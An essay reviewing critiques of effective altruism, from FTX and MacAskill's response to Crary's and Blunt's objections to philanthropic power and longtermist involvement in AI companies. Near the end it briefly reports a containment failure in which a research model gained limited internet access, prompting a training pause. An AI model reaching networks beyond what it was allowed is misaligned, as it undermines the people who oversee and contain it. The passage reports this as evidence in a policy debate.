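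Three months before FTX collapsed, Zoe Cremer complained to *The New Yorker* that effective altruists now had to sit through three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". She said people assumed that a man who was good at crypto must be good at public policy.

There had been earlier warnings. Early in Alameda's history, a group of Bankman-Fried's colleagues complained that he was reckless and told him they would leave if he didn't, which they then did. MacAskill, who knew several of them, replies that by 2021 they had mostly decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had grown up. One kept most of his life savings on FTX. Venture capital firms had invested in FTX, and the financial writer Michael Lewis, who was following Bankman-Fried around for a book, noticed nothing wrong. In September 2022 MacAskill heard from Lewis that FTX was trying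 to raise money from the Saudis, which struck him as odd. He asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether the company was in trouble. Singh said it wasn't, and later pleaded guilty to fraud.

All this makes it very believable that MacAskill did not know, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that money had made the movement less curious. By his own account, when he approached the newly rich Bankman-Fried in 2021, he mainly wanted to learn whether Bankman-Fried would still give the money away. He describes no similar effort at that stage to find out how FTX was making it. He then presented Bankman-Fried on podcasts as a success of earning to give. Unlike an investor who misjudges a company and loses money, a movement that vouches for a donor also puts the people who believe it at risk. Táíwò and Stein say that Bankman-Fried's reputation for altruism helped him attract investment.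 If they are right, he was getting something valuable in exchange for his donations.

MacAskill now accepts much of this. He says that effective altruists should stop assuming they are more honest than other people because they give generously or don't eat meat. He also says they should put less trust in venture capitalists, who lose the same amount whether a company was crooked or just unprofitable. Above all, he wants better governance, meaning boards (he had heard that FTX didn't have one), outside oversight and people who are free to object.

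### Fortunes honestly earned

Writing before Bankman-Fried's trial, Crary calls the suspicions of fraud "a sideshow", because she objects to longtermist philanthropy even when it is conducted "with rigorous legality". She argues that large foundations decide what counts as a public good while answering to hardly anyone, and that their tax exemptions cost the public money that voters could otherwise have directed. In her view, longtermism makes this worse because its moral reasoning ignores the economy that produced its donors' fortunes, which lets them see themselves as saviours. Bankman-Fried fits this description, and when Democrats proposed a tax on billionaires, he told *The New York Times* that it might do "hugely negative collateral damage".

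In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the political theorist Blunt reaches a similar conclusion without relying on an objection to capitalism. He belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person is kind. He imagines a billionaire who comes to your door, offers you a far better life if you become his slave, and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, and he expects his readers to do the same. The slave's better life is a privilege that the master can withdraw whenever he likes.

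Blunt applies this to the Gates Foundation, which spends about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as Australia spends on foreign aid. He grants that it does good work and that it prepared for a pandemic sooner than governments did, partly because it had fewer constraints. But he says people also praise dictators for efficiency, and most political philosophers would not accept a Caligula to get a Marcus Aurelius. He thinks longtermists are especially prone to this mistake because the threat of extinction resembles the "supreme emergency" that rulers invoke when they want to set the law aside. MacAskill's rule against doing harm does not reassure him, because a doctor's oath means little without a professional body to enforce it, and donors have no such body.

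A research institute at Oxford can refuse a grant, whereas a slave can't resign, so the comparison with slavery doesn't fit the institute. That objection is less convincing for a patient in a country whose health programmes depend on the foundation's priorities, because the patient never had the chance to accept or refuse anything.

A harder problem for Blunt is that control by voters is not the same as control by the people affected. A child with malaria in Congo can't vote in American elections, and neither can people who will be born in the twenty-fourth century. During the pandemic, an elected president moved to take the United States out of the World Health Organization, which left the Gates Foundation in line to become its largest funder. Someone who cares about the sick might reasonably have been glad of a billionaire's money. Blunt could answer that the world should not have had to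 depend on his goodwill. That seems right, but it's an argument for building better public institutions before taking the private ones away.

This charge is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because it would stand even if every donor were honest and longtermism were true. Spencer made a smaller version of the point in 2019, about a foundation that might govern Mars. The charge also leads to practical proposals. Cremer has asked for more democracy inside effective altruist organisations, internal checks on power and protection for whistle-blowers. Táíwò and Stein favour "participatory funding", in which the people a charity affects have a say over its money. MacAskill's new interest in governance addresses part of the charge, but the oversight he describes would mainly stop powerful people from behaving badly, while Blunt asks why they should have the power.

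### AI companies and the argument within the left

After FTX collapsed, critics turned to the companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match people in most or all kinds of thinking. Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, from June 2024, that nobody did more to start the race for AGI than those who say it could kill everyone. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, yet he invested early in DeepMind, then contributed $25 million to Anthropic and led a $124 million funding round for it. Yudkowsky, who now wants the research stopped, helped found a conference after which DeepMind's Demis Hassabis obtained $1.85 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and four months later announced his own AI company.

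According to Torres, these people thought somebody would build AGI eventually and that it had better be them. The reasoning resembles earning to give, since both justify joining an industry despite doubts about it because someone worse would otherwise take the place. The history is the strong part of the essay. It does not support Torres's conclusion that governments should not listen to people responsible for the mess, because people who helped create a danger may still be right about it. The word "doomers" is also too broad, because it groups Yudkowsky with Musk and Sam Altman, though he wants to shut down the laboratories they were building.

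Crary (2026) argues in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, that longtermism lets AI companies present building AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project. She calls this the laundering of reputations on an unprecedented scale. In her view, AI safety deals only with "a theoretical rogue AGI" and leaves out lost privacy, biased algorithms, exploited workers and the energy that data centres use. She also doubts that language models will become agents, because she thinks agency requires being able to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. She calls the belief that AGI is imminent "more religious than scientific" if it rests on hopes that such abilities will simply emerge.

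Crary is more convincing about the promises than about the warnings. A company that expects to cure ageing and settle the galaxy can use those goals to justify its electricity use. It is less clear what a company gains by warning that its product might kill people, and Crary herself observes that AI leaders have moved from alarm to simple enthusiasm during Donald Trump's second term. If the warnings had been such useful cover, the companies would probably have kept making them.

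The word "theoretical" was also soon out of date. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This containment failure came five months after Crary's talk. Her account of agency may be good philosophy, but a model can use a network connection without reflecting on whether it ought to.

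The episode shows that keeping control of AI systems is already a practical problem. It is a long way from human extinction, and it doesn't show how likely extinction is. Judging whether concern about extinction distracts from other harms requires evidence about budgets and laws. Crary says that people worried about rogue AI often try to block other kinds of regulation, but she names no law that they stopped. Some of the work also overlaps, since an inspector with the power to enter a laboratory could ask about both containment and working conditions.

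Parts of the left already took the danger of extinction from AI seriously. In Jacobin in 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely did so on anti-capitalist grounds. This position is consistent with socialism, because companies that compete to be first have a motive to skimp on safety. If something goes wrong, everybody else suffers the harm, as when a factory dumps its waste in a river. On this view, capitalism makes the danger worse, and a critic who dismisses the danger is too lenient with the companies. Torres and Crary distrust the companies at least as much as Lovely does, but they disagree with him about whether the talk of extinction describes a threat or mainly serves the people who profit from AI.

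Even if Lovely is right, it doesn't follow that Tallinn or Moskovitz should decide which safety research gets funded. Blunt's objection to private power would also still apply if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A government could tax AI fortunes and fund the research itself, though its impartiality would be doubtful if it wanted its own country to win the AI race. Participatory funding is harder to arrange for AI safety than for malaria, where a charity can ask the people who sleep under the nets. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived afterwards, and a charity can't consult all of them.
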